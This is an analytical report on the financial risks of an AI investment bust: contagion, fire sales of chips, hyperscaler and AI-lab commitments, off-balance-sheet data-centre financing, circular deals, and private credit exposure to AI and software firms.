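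Global Finance's *AI's Financial Circle Game* quotes the analyst Gregory Blotnick, who warned that trouble at Amazon, Meta, Microsoft or Alphabet "could rapidly cascade to others" through their AI investments. The four companies' businesses together brought in $451 billion of cash in 2024, before investment. In the same article, Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies financial bubbles, noted that Nvidia and Microsoft could afford to lose their AI investments. Eisenberg and Noe's formula supports Odlyzko's view of these companies, because a company with that much cash can lose a large customer and still pay its own debts. A chain of defaults that reaches it will probably stop there. Investors were more worried about Oracle, whose shares fell 30% in one quarter, partly because of doubts that OpenAI could pay for the computing power it had ordered.

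### Forced sales

A lender can often seize the assets of a borrower that doesn't pay, but then it has to find a buyer. In *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity* (1992), Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained why the price may be far below what the assets could earn if they were well used. The company that could make the best use of a specialised asset is usually a competitor of the seller. When the whole industry is in trouble, the competitors are short of money too. The lender must then hold a fire sale, selling to an outsider who has less use for the asset and pays less.

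In *Do Asset Fire Sales Exist?* (1998), Todd Pulvino found evidence for this theory in the market for used aircraft. He reported that airlines short of money got lower prices than healthier airlines for comparable planes. They were also more likely to sell to buyers outside the industry, especially when the market was weak.

AI chips fit the theory better than aircraft do. Hyperscalers, neoclouds and labs can use them in large numbers, but few other companies can. If returns on AI disappoint, all the likely buyers will probably have more computing power than they need. Data-centre buildings are easier to sell. The Economist's *What if the AI investment boom faces a chill that shocks markets* points out that the shells and their new power capacity could have other uses, but that more than half of capex has gone on servers and chips that become obsolete within a few years.

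Chips have short useful lives, so it is risky to buy them cheaply and wait for demand to return. If demand collapsed for two years and then recovered completely, a chip with four useful years left would lose half of its remaining income, while a railway tunnel with 40 years left would lose a twentieth. Patient investors with cash might therefore buy tunnels during a slump and keep the price from falling further, but they would have little reason to do the same for chips.

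In *The AI investment race*, the losses from fire sales grow with debt, partly because borrowers with more debt have to sell more when prices fall. Suppose a neocloud owns chips worth 100, and its loan contract limits its debt to 75% of their value. The price of chips then falls by 10%, so they are worth 90. If the neocloud owes 60, it is still within the limit and sells nothing. If it owes 70, it has to sell chips worth 10 and use the money to repay part of the loan. If it owes 75, it has to sell chips worth 30, a third of its chips.

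Other neoclouds with similar loans will be selling at the same time, which pushes the price down further. The neocloud that owed 70 now has chips worth 80 and a debt of 60. If the price falls by another 5%, it has to sell chips worth 12, more than it sold the first time. Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen call this a loss spiral in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (2009). The falling price can also hurt a company that sells nothing, because its chips become worth less as security for its next loan.

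A fire sale happens only when healthy buyers are scarce. If one neocloud failed while chips were still in short supply, the hyperscalers would probably compete for its equipment, and its lenders might recover most of their money. Even in a general slump, part of the seller's loss is the buyer's gain. If someone pays 40 for chips that will earn 70, the buyer gains the difference of 30. The economy as a whole loses when the chips stand idle or go to someone who makes worse use of them. The failed neocloud's lenders take their loss in either case.

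### Lenders and shoppers pull back

So far the furniture maker has lost nothing. It has no AI customers and owns no chips. It may still find credit harder to get if its own finances weaken, or if its lenders have lost money elsewhere.

Ben Bernanke, Mark Gertler and Simon Gilchrist studied the borrower's side in *The Financial Accelerator in a Quantitative Business Cycle Framework* (1999). In their model, lenders know less about a business than its owners do. If a borrower says it can't pay, the lender has to spend money to find out whether that is true. Lenders have to do this less often when the owners have put in more of their own money.

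Suppose the furniture maker wants to build a factory for $10 million. After a year the factory could be worth anything between $5 million and $15 million, with every value equally likely, and investigating a default costs the lender $1 million. If the owners put in $4 million and borrow $6 million, the factory has a 10% chance of being worth less than the loan, so the expected cost of investigation is $100,000, or 1.7% of the loan. If the owners have only $2 million and must borrow $8 million, the chance rises to 30% and the expected cost to $300,000, or nearly 4% of the loan. The lender passes this cost on through a higher interest rate.

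In a downturn, companies' net worth falls, so borrowing costs them more. They invest less, which reduces their suppliers' earnings and the prices of buildings and machines. That lowers the net worth of other companies, which then also pay more to borrow. Bernanke, Gertler and Gilchrist called this loop the financial accelerator. In their simulations, it made the initial effect of an interest rate change on output about 50% larger and nearly doubled the effect on investment.

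The accelerator makes an existing downturn worse, so the AI bust would make the furniture maker a riskier borrower only if it reduced the company's sales or the value of its property.

Even a safe borrower can lose its loan when the lender is in trouble. Bengt Holmström and Jean Tirole modelled this in *Financial Intermediation, Loanable Funds, and the Real Sector* (1997). Suppose a bank has lent out 100, using 10 of its own capital and 90 from depositors, and regulators require its capital to be at least 10% of its loans. If it loses 3 on AI loans, its capital falls to 7, which can support only 70 of loans. It still has 97, so it has to cut lending by 27 or raise new capital. In Holmström and Tirole's model, the companies with the least net worth lose their funding first.

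Lenders with little debt of their own don't multiply losses like this. A fund that has lent 100 of its investors' money and loses 3 still has 97 in loans and doesn't need to call any of them in. Most banks also hold more capital than the minimum, so a small loss may not force them to cut lending. The effect of AI losses on the furniture maker therefore depends on which lenders suffer them and how much those lenders have borrowed.

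Falling share prices could also hurt the furniture maker through its customers. According to the BIS, US households' holdings of shares and mutual funds have more than doubled relative to their disposable income since 2010, to roughly two years' worth of that income. Shares also make up a larger part of household wealth than they did in late 1998, during the dotcom boom.

Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek estimated in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (2021) that US households cut their yearly spending by about 3.2 cents for every dollar they lose on shares. At that rate, a 30% fall in share prices would reduce spending by about 1.9% of disposable income, compared with less than 1% in 2010. The cut would be uneven, because wealthy households own most of the shares and people can put off buying a sofa more easily than buying food. A drop in spending this large could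 help cause a recession, but it would probably not stop sound companies from borrowing.

Shareholders outside the United States would lose money too. US shares make up about 64% of the MSCI Global index, a measure of share prices around the world, according to the BIS. A Dutch saver with €10,000 in a fund that tracks the index has about €6,400 in US companies. A 30% fall in US shares would cost the saver about €1,900, even if other markets didn't move. The effect would vary by country. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) describes the wealth effects of the boom itself as sizeable but different across countries.

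### What stops a cascade

Defaults stop spreading when a loss reaches someone who can absorb it without defaulting. The neocloud's owners absorbed 30 of the missing 60. If its lender is a fund with no debt, the fund's investors absorb the other 30 and nobody else defaults. VoxEU's *Of AI bubbles and crashes* argues that policymakers therefore have little reason to worry about a bubble financed with shares, even if investors lose heavily. It makes exceptions for bubbles that encourage risk-taking elsewhere and for AI investment that relies on bank credit.

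The Economist also thinks the financial system could probably absorb an AI bust, because large technology companies have paid for much of the investment in data centres out of profits. It contrasts this with Britain's railway bust in the 1860s, which left banks with big losses and led to a credit crunch. But past profits protect lenders only from losses on the data centres those profits paid for. In their January Bulletin, Aldasoro and colleagues expected AI companies to rely less on cash and more on debt because of the size of future investment. When a company builds a new data centre mostly with borrowed money, it has less of its own money in the project than in earlier ones to absorb losses before they reach lenders.

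Collateral, an asset that the lender may take if the borrower defaults, also limits losses. If the neocloud's lenders can seize its chips and sell them for 20, they lose 10 instead of 30. Collateral protects them less in a fire sale, when the chips might fetch only 5. It can also shift losses to others, since a cooling company with an unpaid bill and no collateral has to wait until the secured lenders are paid. The collateral may be worth less than a lender thinks if the borrower has also promised it to someone else. The BIS warned of this danger in data centre deals with poorly disclosed terms.

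Lenders and borrowers can also renegotiate. The neocloud has 60 now and owes 90. Suppose it needs 10 to stay open until next year, when it could earn another 40. Its lenders could take 50 now and 40 next year, and get everything back. A single lender would probably agree if it trusted the forecast. With hundreds of bondholders, each would rather let the others wait while it collects its own money in full. For many US bonds, a 1939 law makes agreement harder by letting each holder refuse a delay or a cut in payments outside bankruptcy. Private credit loans are easier to renegotiate because they usually have only a few lenders. But a lender can keep granting extensions to a company that will never recover, which postpones the loss and hides it from everyone else.

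Finally, a lender is much safer if its own investors can't withdraw their money. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983) how a sound bank can fail because depositors expect one another to withdraw. The bank has lent their money out for years and can't recover it quickly without selling loans at a loss, so the last depositors to withdraw may get nothing. A fund that locks up its investors' money doesn't have this problem, so it can hold a troubled loan until the borrower recovers or the market for its assets improves.

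The right to refuse withdrawals protects a fund only if the fund is willing to use it. The BIS had already seen some lending funds pay investors they could have refused. Their managers may have feared that nobody would invest in a fund that had once refused withdrawals.

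## Who owes what: company accounts and financing contracts

The danger in an AI bust depends largely on whether the companies that have promised the most money can afford to lose it. The largest hyperscalers entered the boom with high profits and little debt. By autumn 2026, most were spending more cash than their businesses brought in, and they had signed contracts for several more years of heavy spending.

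### Cash and revenue at the hyperscalers

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent just over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. Three of the four had negative free cash flow in the quarter, as 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, reported:

| Company | Capex, Q3 2026 | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 | Planned capex, 2026 |
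|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | −$33.5 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |

Over the previous twelve months the four companies still had a combined surplus of $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Some of the drop has little to do with data centres. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine and stocked up on chips that it sells to others. Microsoft's cash flow, on the other hand, would have looked worse if some outside suppliers had delivered computing capacity on time. The rating agency S&P expects six large AI spenders, including Oracle and SpaceX, to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029.

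The five hyperscalers have spent most of the $1 trillion or more of capex that the BIS reported in June for 2025 and 2026. Fitzgerald's growth rates imply that the four companies in the table spent roughly $400 billion in 2025. They spent $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and plan to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. Their two-year total, which excludes Oracle, would be about $1.1 trillion, and they had spent more than $900 billion of it by the end of September. These totals include some spending unrelated to AI. Amazon, for example, spent only $51 billion of its third-quarter capex on its cloud division, AWS.

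Revenue has grown quickly too. AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud together took in about $110 billion in the quarter, roughly $39 billion more than a year earlier. Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $31 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*), partly because Google began selling its own AI chips to outside customers. These figures include ordinary services such as storage and databases, so they don't show what AI alone earned. Meta has no comparable cloud business and earns its return mainly through better-targeted advertising. Its revenue rose 26% to $64.6 billion (Xinhua, 2026, *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct*), but outsiders can't tell how much of the rise came from AI.

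Capex reduces profits more slowly than it reduces cash, because companies spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. Alphabet said that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. That is roughly $33 billion in one quarter, which adds $5.6 billion a year in depreciation for six years. Four such quarters would add $22 billion to yearly costs, half of Google Cloud's current annualized operating profit. If AI revenue stopped growing now, Alphabet's profits would keep falling for some time as it recorded this depreciation.

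### Revenue and promises at the AI labs

The labs have promised far more relative to their income. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports 2025 revenue of $13 billion for OpenAI and $4 billion for Anthropic. By March 2026 both had reported annualised revenue of about $19 billion, the amount they would earn in a year if sales stayed at their latest level.

OpenAI has agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle and $250 billion from Microsoft. Together, the two contracts are worth about 42 times OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Anthropic rents a data centre called Colossus 1 from SpaceX, which now owns the AI lab xAI, for about $1.25 billion a month, according to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030*. That is $15 billion a year, nearly four times Anthropic's 2025 revenue. The labs can make these payments only if their sales continue to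 grow very fast or investors cover the difference.

Estimates of the revenue the whole industry needs vary widely. Ramzanali cites analysts at the bank J.P. Morgan, who expected $5 trillion of AI infrastructure investment over five years and thought annual revenue of $650 billion would justify it. The consultancy Bain put the necessary revenue at $2 trillion. Even the lower figure is about 17 times what the two labs together were earning in March, although the hyperscalers' own AI sales would also count towards it.

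### Plans, announcements and signed commitments

A signed contract is much harder to get out of than a spending plan or an announced deal. A hyperscaler can cut planned capex at any time before it places the orders. Announced deals can also fall through. In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, but two months later Nvidia told its shareholders there was no assurance of a final agreement.

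By late October, the five hyperscalers had disclosed more than $3 trillion of future commitments, according to a Bloomberg count described in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). About $1.3 trillion was rent on leases that had not yet begun, and $1.9 trillion was for other purchases, such as equipment, construction and energy. Alphabet accounted for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta for more than $800 billion.

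This total includes some things unrelated to data centres, such as content licences at Alphabet and Amazon. IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026) points out that it leaves out existing leases and debts, and that Microsoft's figure for orders dates from June. The total also overlaps with planned capex. If Alphabet has ordered $10 billion of servers for next year, they are a commitment today and will become capex when they arrive, so adding the two totals would count the servers twice.

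When Meta's payments fall due matters as much as their total. Just under half of its commitments, about $390 billion, are for leases that have not started, some of which run for 30 years. Spread evenly over 30 years, that rent would be $13 billion a year, which Meta could easily pay. The other $400 billion or so would be harder to pay if it fell due within a few years, since Meta's operations brought in $116 billion of cash in 2025.

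Hyperscalers also hold contracts with their own customers. Microsoft's customers have signed contracts for $677 billion of future services, up 73% in a year. But Microsoft disclosed in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its backlog of such contracts at the time. A contract with a lab that depends on new investment protects Microsoft's lenders much less than one with a large bank or a government.

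### Ordinary bonds

Hyperscalers have borrowed mainly by selling bonds. They sold more than $100 billion in 2025, mostly with terms of over five years, according to the BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). The June report concludes that companies increasingly finance AI investment with debt, based on the yearly change in long-term debt at seven hyperscalers and 43 infrastructure providers since 2017. These figures come from the companies' own accounts, so they would miss debt that a hyperscaler has kept off its balance sheet.

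Meta's reported long-term debt rose by more than 40% in six months, from $58.7 billion at the end of 2025 to $83.7 billion.

An ordinary bond is a claim on the whole company. If one of Meta's data centres turns out to be useless, Meta still has to pay its bondholders, and it can use money from advertising to do so. The shareholders bear the loss through lower profits. Bondholders lose money only if the entire company runs short of cash, or if they sell their bonds after the price has fallen.

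The bonds may outlast the equipment they finance. If a company buys servers with a ten-year bond and retires them after six years, it still owes the full amount for another four years and may have to borrow again to replace them. This isn't a problem while the company as a whole earns enough to cover its debts, but it would be much more serious for a neocloud that sells only computing power.

### Data centres that someone else owns

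A hyperscaler can also leave the borrowing to a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that owns the data centre, borrows against it and rents it to the hyperscaler. The March BIS analysis calls this "shadow borrowing" because the hyperscaler takes on payments that resemble debt but keeps most of the debt itself off its balance sheet. The analysis expresses the views of three BIS officials, Egemen Eren, Ingomar Krohn and Karamfil Todorov (Bloomberg Law, *AI Hyperscalers' Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks*, 2026). In the arrangement they describe, the hyperscaler owns a minority stake, signs a long lease and may guarantee part of the debt, while private credit funds and other investors lend the money.

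Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is one of the best-documented examples. Meta announced the deal with the investment firm Blue Owl in October 2025. Blue Owl's funds own 80% of the vehicle and Meta owns 20%. The two companies expected the buildings and their power, cooling and network equipment to cost $27 billion. Blue Owl's funds hold their stake through a company called Beignet Investor, which sold about $27 billion of bonds due in 2049, mostly to the asset manager Pimco. S&P rated these bonds A+, one step below Meta's own debt.

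Meta will start paying rent in 2029, according to Fitzgerald. The first lease lasts only four years, after which Meta can extend it or leave. To make this acceptable to lenders, Meta gave a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves during that time and the campus is worth less than a certain amount, Meta must pay cash to the vehicle, subject to certain conditions.

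Suppose Meta leaves in 2033, when the debt is $24 billion and Meta has guaranteed that the campus will be worth at least that much. (These figures are invented.) AI has disappointed, and the campus would sell for only $10 billion. Meta pays the missing $14 billion, so the bondholders get all their money back. The vehicle's owners, including Meta, lose everything they invested in it, so Blue Owl's investors lose money even though Meta has kept its promises.

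Without the guarantee, the bondholders would receive $10 billion and lose $14 billion, or 58% of what they were owed. They would lose the same amount if the conditions for payment were not met, and somewhat less if Meta went bankrupt and could pay only part of the guarantee. The guarantee ends around 2045 but the bonds run until 2049, so for the last four years repayment depends on Meta's decision to stay or on the value of a 16-year-old data centre. The bondholders' potential loss in that period depends on how much of the debt the vehicle has already repaid.

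An exit clause is therefore much riskier for lenders without a guarantee. The BIS warned in June that many third-party data centres have leases with exit clauses and poorly disclosed terms, but it didn't report how many also have guarantees. Some of their lenders may be less well protected than Hyperion's, though a four-year lease doesn't necessarily let the tenant leave for free.

The hyperscaler's accounts show only part of this. Meta reported $90.3 billion in cash and securities as of 30 June 2026, more than its $83.7 billion of long-term debt. If Hyperion's bonds counted as Meta's own, its debt would be about $111 billion, exceeding its cash and securities by about $20 billion. Meta could still carry that much debt comfortably, but a weaker tenant with several such campuses might owe much more than appears on its balance sheet.

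### Loans secured on chips

Neoclouds can't borrow as cheaply as Meta, so they often offer their chips as security. In July 2025 CoreWeave announced a $2.6 billion loan to buy equipment for a contract with OpenAI, at an interest rate 4 percentage points above a benchmark. A CoreWeave subsidiary owes the debt and owns the equipment. The lenders rely first on OpenAI's payments and then on the resale value of the chips.

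Because chips lose value quickly, lenders want to be repaid quickly. Suppose a subsidiary buys chips for 100, borrows 80 and repays 20 a year. The chips normally lose a quarter of their original value each year, but in a slump they sell for half what they would normally be worth. The table shows what happens if the customer stops paying and the lenders sell the chips.

| Customer stops after | Debt still owed | Normal value of chips | Slump value | Lenders' loss in a slump |
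|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 60 | 75 | 37.5 | 22.5 |
| 2 years | 40 | 50 | 25 | 15 |
| 3 years | 20 | 25 | 12.5 | 7.5 |

The lenders lose nothing if only this customer fails and the chips keep their normal value. In a slump, they lose more than a third of the remaining debt no matter when the customer stops paying, but the amount shrinks as the subsidiary repays the loan. An AI bust would therefore hurt lenders most if it came soon after a wave of new loans. If the parent company has guaranteed the loan, lenders can also claim the shortfall from the parent, although a neocloud parent may well be in trouble at the same time as its customer.

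How much a neocloud must earn from its chips also depends on when it bought them. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* measures a chip's output by the data it moves from memory, because memory speed usually limits how fast a chip can produce tokens. An Nvidia GB300 chip bought at 2026's high prices has to earn about 17 cents per petabyte (a million gigabytes) to cover all its costs. Older H100 chips that their owner has already paid for can run without a loss at about 5 cents per petabyte.

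According to the paper's cost formula, running a GB300 costs only about 2.5 cents per petabyte, and recovering its purchase price takes about another 15 cents. If competition from older chips pushed the market price down to 10 cents, the owner would keep the GB300 running but recover only about half of what it paid, so a chip in constant use could still be poor security for a loan.

In the paper's scenario model, the riskiest year to buy chips depends on whether customers keep paying high prices for the best models. If they do, chips bought in 2026 do worst. If those prices fall along with the price of basic AI services, chips bought in 2028 and 2029 do worst. Chips bought in 2027 do reasonably well in both cases. The model relies on uncertain assumptions about memory prices and demand, but the results suggest that a lender should want to know when the chips were bought as well as their type.

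### The Oracle–OpenAI contract

OpenAI's contract with Oracle is worth $300 billion over five years, according to *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts* (Scott, 2026). That averages $60 billion a year, more than Oracle's revenue of $57 billion in its financial year to May 2025.

Oracle has to build or rent the data centres and fill them with chips before OpenAI pays for most of the service. It raised $20 billion in November 2026, according to Dina's *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (2026). Oracle then said that it had "all the funding we need" for the contract, including vendor financing, and that its campus in Abilene, Texas, was nearly complete. It expects free cash flow to turn positive again in 2028 and to exceed $30 billion in its 2029 financial year, according to webindia123's *Oracle says OpenAI contract fully funded, targets over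 USD 30 billion* (2026).

The completed funding removes the danger that Oracle might run out of money halfway through construction, but OpenAI might still be unable to pay. If anything, more lenders and suppliers now depend on OpenAI's payments. With vendor financing, a supplier delivers equipment before it has been fully paid, so it becomes a lender to Oracle. Oracle also plans to ask customers to pay in advance, which would leave them with some of the risk that Oracle fails to deliver.

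Suppose Oracle pays $45 billion a year for the rent, power, chips and interest needed to serve OpenAI. If OpenAI pays the full $60 billion, Oracle earns $15 billion. If OpenAI can pay only half, Oracle loses $15 billion a year unless it finds other customers for the spare capacity. Oracle's shareholders would take the first loss. Its bondholders would be at risk if the losses continued, since Oracle owed more than $100 billion in late 2025. The companies that own the data centres, and the banks that lent to them, would lose money only if Oracle stopped paying rent.

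Oracle's leases also last much longer than OpenAI's contract. In December 2025 Oracle disclosed $248 billion of leases that had not yet begun, almost all for data centres and computing capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years. If it paid this rent evenly over 17 years, about $175 billion would fall due after the first five. Not all of the leases are for OpenAI, and another customer might take over the space. But if demand for AI is weak when OpenAI's contract ends, Oracle could still owe a decade of rent on data centres for which it has no customer.

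Oracle has promised to pay rent for longer than its main customer has promised to pay Oracle, whereas Meta rents at Hyperion for four years at a time and can leave at a price.

### Circular financing

In a circular deal, some of the supplier's money comes back to it as revenue. Suppose a hyperscaler invests $10 billion in an AI lab, which agrees to buy $30 billion of computing power from it. Once the lab has spent the first $10 billion, the hyperscaler has as much cash as before the deal, minus the cost of providing the service. But it can report $10 billion of revenue and owns a stake in the lab. The remaining $20 billion must come from the lab's customers or other investors.

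If demand falls, the hyperscaler can lose its stake and the other $20 billion of revenue while still having to pay for the data centre it built to serve the lab. Its own shareholders bear these losses first. A developer that borrowed to build a data centre for the hyperscaler has not invested in the lab, but it may also lose money if the hyperscaler does not renew the lease.

The BIS charted multi-year commitments announced as of April 2026, on an axis that runs to $800 billion. It split the AI labs' spending and the revenue expected by hyperscalers and chip makers into circular and arm's-length deals. It concluded that circular and similar private arrangements make up "a sizeable share" of the sector's financing and future revenue, but gave no percentage in the text. The figures come partly from press reports and estimates, and companies may never pay what they have announced.

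These stakes have a large effect on reported profits. Amazon earned $62.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but that included $53.4 billion of pre-tax income from outside its operations, mainly from its investments in Anthropic. Its free cash flow over the twelve months to June was −$7.6 billion. In the third quarter, Alphabet's net income fell by about 25%, mainly because its investments in other companies lost value. Cash from operations is therefore a better guide than reported profit to whether a hyperscaler can repay its debts, and most of these gains and losses can be ignored for that purpose.

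Suppliers have long lent money to their customers. Ramzanali argues that buying shares in customers on this scale appears to be new, and warns that a small problem at one company could spread quickly to all the others. But shares are less likely than loans to lead to a chain of defaults, because the customer doesn't have to repay the money.

### Contractors that build the data centres

EPC contractors usually receive payment in stages, as they complete parts of a project. Between payments, they have to pay workers and subcontractors and order equipment such as transformers, which can take years to arrive. Many borrow to cover these costs, and some also borrow to buy competitors or expand. Their lenders depend on a steady flow of new projects.

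Contractors tend to have thin profit margins, so even a moderate fall in revenue can be dangerous. Suppose one has yearly revenue of $1 billion. It spends $800 million on materials and labour, which it can cut when it has less work, and $150 million on offices, equipment and permanent staff, which it can't cut quickly. That leaves $50 million, enough to pay $16 million of interest on a $200 million debt. If hyperscalers cancel projects and revenue falls by 40%, the contractor still spends $480 million on materials and labour and $150 million on fixed costs, so it loses $30 million before paying any interest.

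Contracts can limit a contractor's losses when a customer cancels a project, because the customer often has to pay for finished work and for equipment already on order. The contractor can also move its electricians and engineers to other projects, especially while the power grid needs so much investment. This would be harder if high interest rates had also stopped other construction.

Some large contractors look fairly strong, despite the BIS's general remark about weak balance sheets. Quanta Services, which builds power lines and electrical systems in the United States, has an investment-grade credit rating. Smaller firms that depend on one or two data centre projects are probably in more danger, but many don't publish accounts, so it is hard to know how many could survive a long pause.

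### The same asset pledged twice

The double pledging that the BIS warned of can make a loan look safer than it is. If a neocloud owes $60 million to each of two lenders and has pledged the same $70 million of chips to both, each lender can believe that its loan is fully covered. If the neocloud fails, the chips cover only $70 million of the $120 million it owes them.

The BIS named no case of this, and no confirmed case involving AI data centres appears to be public. US prosecutors say the practice has caused losses elsewhere. Tricolor, which sold used cars on credit to people with poor credit histories, collapsed in September 2025. Prosecutors allege that it had pledged about $2.2 billion of collateral to its lenders when it had only about $1.4 billion, partly by pledging the same car loans more than once.

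Data centres are harder to hide than thousands of car loans, and lenders can send someone to count the chips. In the United States, lenders also normally record their claims in public registers, and the one that files first usually gets paid first. Pledging an asset twice is legal if everyone involved knows about it, as with a second mortgage on a house. The second lender charges a higher interest rate because it is paid after the first. The problem arises when a lender doesn't know about an earlier claim, which is easier to conceal in a private deal with several layers of subsidiaries.

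Several lenders can also depend on the same income without any asset being pledged twice. OpenAI's payments to Oracle help cover Oracle's bonds, its debts to suppliers and the loans of the companies that own the data centres. Each lender may have a valid claim on a different borrower or asset, but they could all face losses at once if OpenAI stopped paying. This shared dependence seems a more likely source of trouble than fraud, and a check of the public registers wouldn't reveal it.

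### Why the strongest hyperscalers can probably pay

Aldasoro and colleagues noted in their January Bulletin that the five hyperscalers had historically carried much less debt relative to their assets than other US companies. The hyperscalers' operations were very profitable and are still growing. Amazon's operations brought in $161 billion of cash in the twelve months to June 2026, a third more than a year earlier and up from $139.5 billion in calendar year 2025.

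Negative free cash flow is also partly a choice. In the third quarter Meta's operations brought in about $32.8 billion, and it spent $34.9 billion on capex. Halving its capex would have left $15 billion, enough at that quarterly rate to repay all the long-term debt it had in June in less than a year and a half. Meta also plans to list non-voting shares in January 2027, which could help pay for future investment without adding debt.

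Long maturities give the companies more time to repay or refinance their debt. If a hyperscaler has $80 billion of bonds that fall due evenly over ten years, it has to repay or replace $8 billion a year. If investors refused to buy any new bonds for two years, it would need $16 billion to repay those falling due, which is less than Meta's operations bring in each quarter at their recent pace. A company with all $80 billion due next year would be in a far more difficult position.

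Signed commitments make capex harder to cut than this suggests. Alphabet's operations generated about $42 billion of cash in the third quarter. At that rate, Alphabet would need more than six years to cover its $1,076 billion of commitments. Many of them run longer than that, and Alphabet will receive useful equipment and energy in return. Still, if AI revenue disappointed, Alphabet would have to keep paying for some capacity it no longer wanted, so its spending would fall more slowly than its investment plans.

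Oracle is the exception among the five. It was the first to have negative free cash flow, it has more debt relative to its earnings than the others, and much of its expected growth depends on one customer. A lender to Oracle therefore takes on much more AI risk than a lender to Microsoft, although the BIS counts both as hyperscalers.

For the other four, the evidence suggests that a bust would lower profits and disappoint shareholders, but that default on their own bonds is very unlikely. However, a hyperscaler protects its lenders by cutting capex, which takes away revenue that chip makers, neoclouds and contractors had been expecting.

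## Loan data on private credit and its ties to banks and insurers

Most private credit funds publish little about their individual loans, so researchers rely on commercial databases and on business development companies (BDCs). BDCs are US funds that lend mainly to small and medium-sized companies and must report every loan to the regulator each quarter.

### Loans to AI companies

In their January Bulletin, Aldasoro and colleagues used records from the data company PitchBook to compare loans to AI companies with other private credit loans. The average AI loan was almost twice as large, but the terms were nearly the same:

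| | AI companies | Other borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Average loan | $169 million | $90 million |
| Spread | 6.2 percentage points | 6.1 percentage points |
| Time to maturity | 4.7 years | 4.8 years |
| Share of loans with collateral | 46% | 48% |

The difference in spreads remained insignificant after accounting for the loan's size and terms and the borrower's age and location. If lenders recover 40% after a default, a spread of 6.2 percentage points covers the expected losses from a default rate of about 10% a year. That is probably enough if AI companies fail one at a time, as other borrowers usually do. But lenders earned almost nothing extra for the risk of many AI companies failing in the same year.

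The Bulletin's total of over $200 billion, almost 8% of private credit loans, covers every borrower that PitchBook classifies under artificial intelligence, big data or cloud technology. This group probably includes many companies that sell ordinary business software over the internet, so the loans that depend on the AI boom may total well below $200 billion. The data may also miss some AI debt. At $169 million per loan, the total represents only about 1,200 loans, while Meta's Hyperion campus alone has about $27 billion of debt, issued as bonds.

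Only about a fifth of private credit funds had lent to any AI company. If the 5% average per fund includes those with no AI loans, the funds that did lend had about a quarter of their loans in AI on average. If a fifth of all AI loans defaulted and lenders recovered half the money, they would lose $20 billion, or 0.8% of all private credit loans. A fund with a quarter of its loans in AI would lose 2.5%.

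Private credit to AI companies could grow quickly. Aldasoro and colleagues projected that it would reach $300–600 billion by 2030, assuming it grows in line with forecasts of AI investment.

The BIS's June figure of about 15% covers the wider group of AI and information technology. The BIS cites the January Bulletin for this figure, but the Bulletin doesn't contain it. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the BIS's *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption* (2026), which puts loans to software-as-a-service firms, which rent out software over the internet, at over $500 billion, or 19% of direct loans. These firms are only one part of the information technology sector, so the two estimates must classify borrowers or funds differently. Neither is a good measure of how much private credit has gone into building AI.

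### Loans to software companies

The best data on software loans come from BDCs. *AI disruption in private credit* (Avalos, Cornelli and Eren, 2026), a BIS staff Bulletin, examined BDC loans up to the end of 2025. About 170 BDCs held some $550 billion in assets and made about a fifth of all US direct loans. They had lent around $115 billion to software firms, about a fifth of their total lending.

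For years these firms looked like ideal borrowers because they had steady subscription income and high margins. But about three quarters of the BDCs' software loans went to makers of products such as productivity and automation tools, which AI can replace most directly. AI can also hurt a software firm that keeps all its customers. If new competitors can develop a similar product cheaply, the firm may have to lower its prices, leaving it less money to pay interest.

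Avalos and colleagues examined about 152,000 observations of loan spreads and found no systematic difference between the spreads paid by software firms and those paid by other technology borrowers. BDCs may have lent only to software firms that were as safe as their other customers. Competition between lenders may also have pushed spreads too low for the risk, in which case a shock would probably cause many losses at once.

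About 60% of the software lending went to firms that borrowed from seven or more BDCs, up from less than 10% in 2015. If a software firm failed with $700 million of debt and its lenders recovered half, a single lender would lose $350 million, while seven equal lenders would lose $50 million each. Sharing the loan makes one failure less likely to ruin a BDC, but many BDCs then report losses in the same quarter, which could worry their investors. The seven lenders may not be fully independent, because one manager often runs several BDCs.

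The five largest BDCs held about 37% of the software loans. A serious decline in the software industry would affect many funds, but these five would bear much of the loss.

### When AI fails and when it succeeds

People often use the term "AI exposure" for two different risks. A neocloud may be unable to repay its loan if demand for AI disappoints, while a firm that sells customer-service software may be unable to repay if AI becomes good enough to replace its product. TBPN Digest's *Private credit's AI exposure* (2026), for example, is about loans to software firms, which it puts at 21% of private credit.

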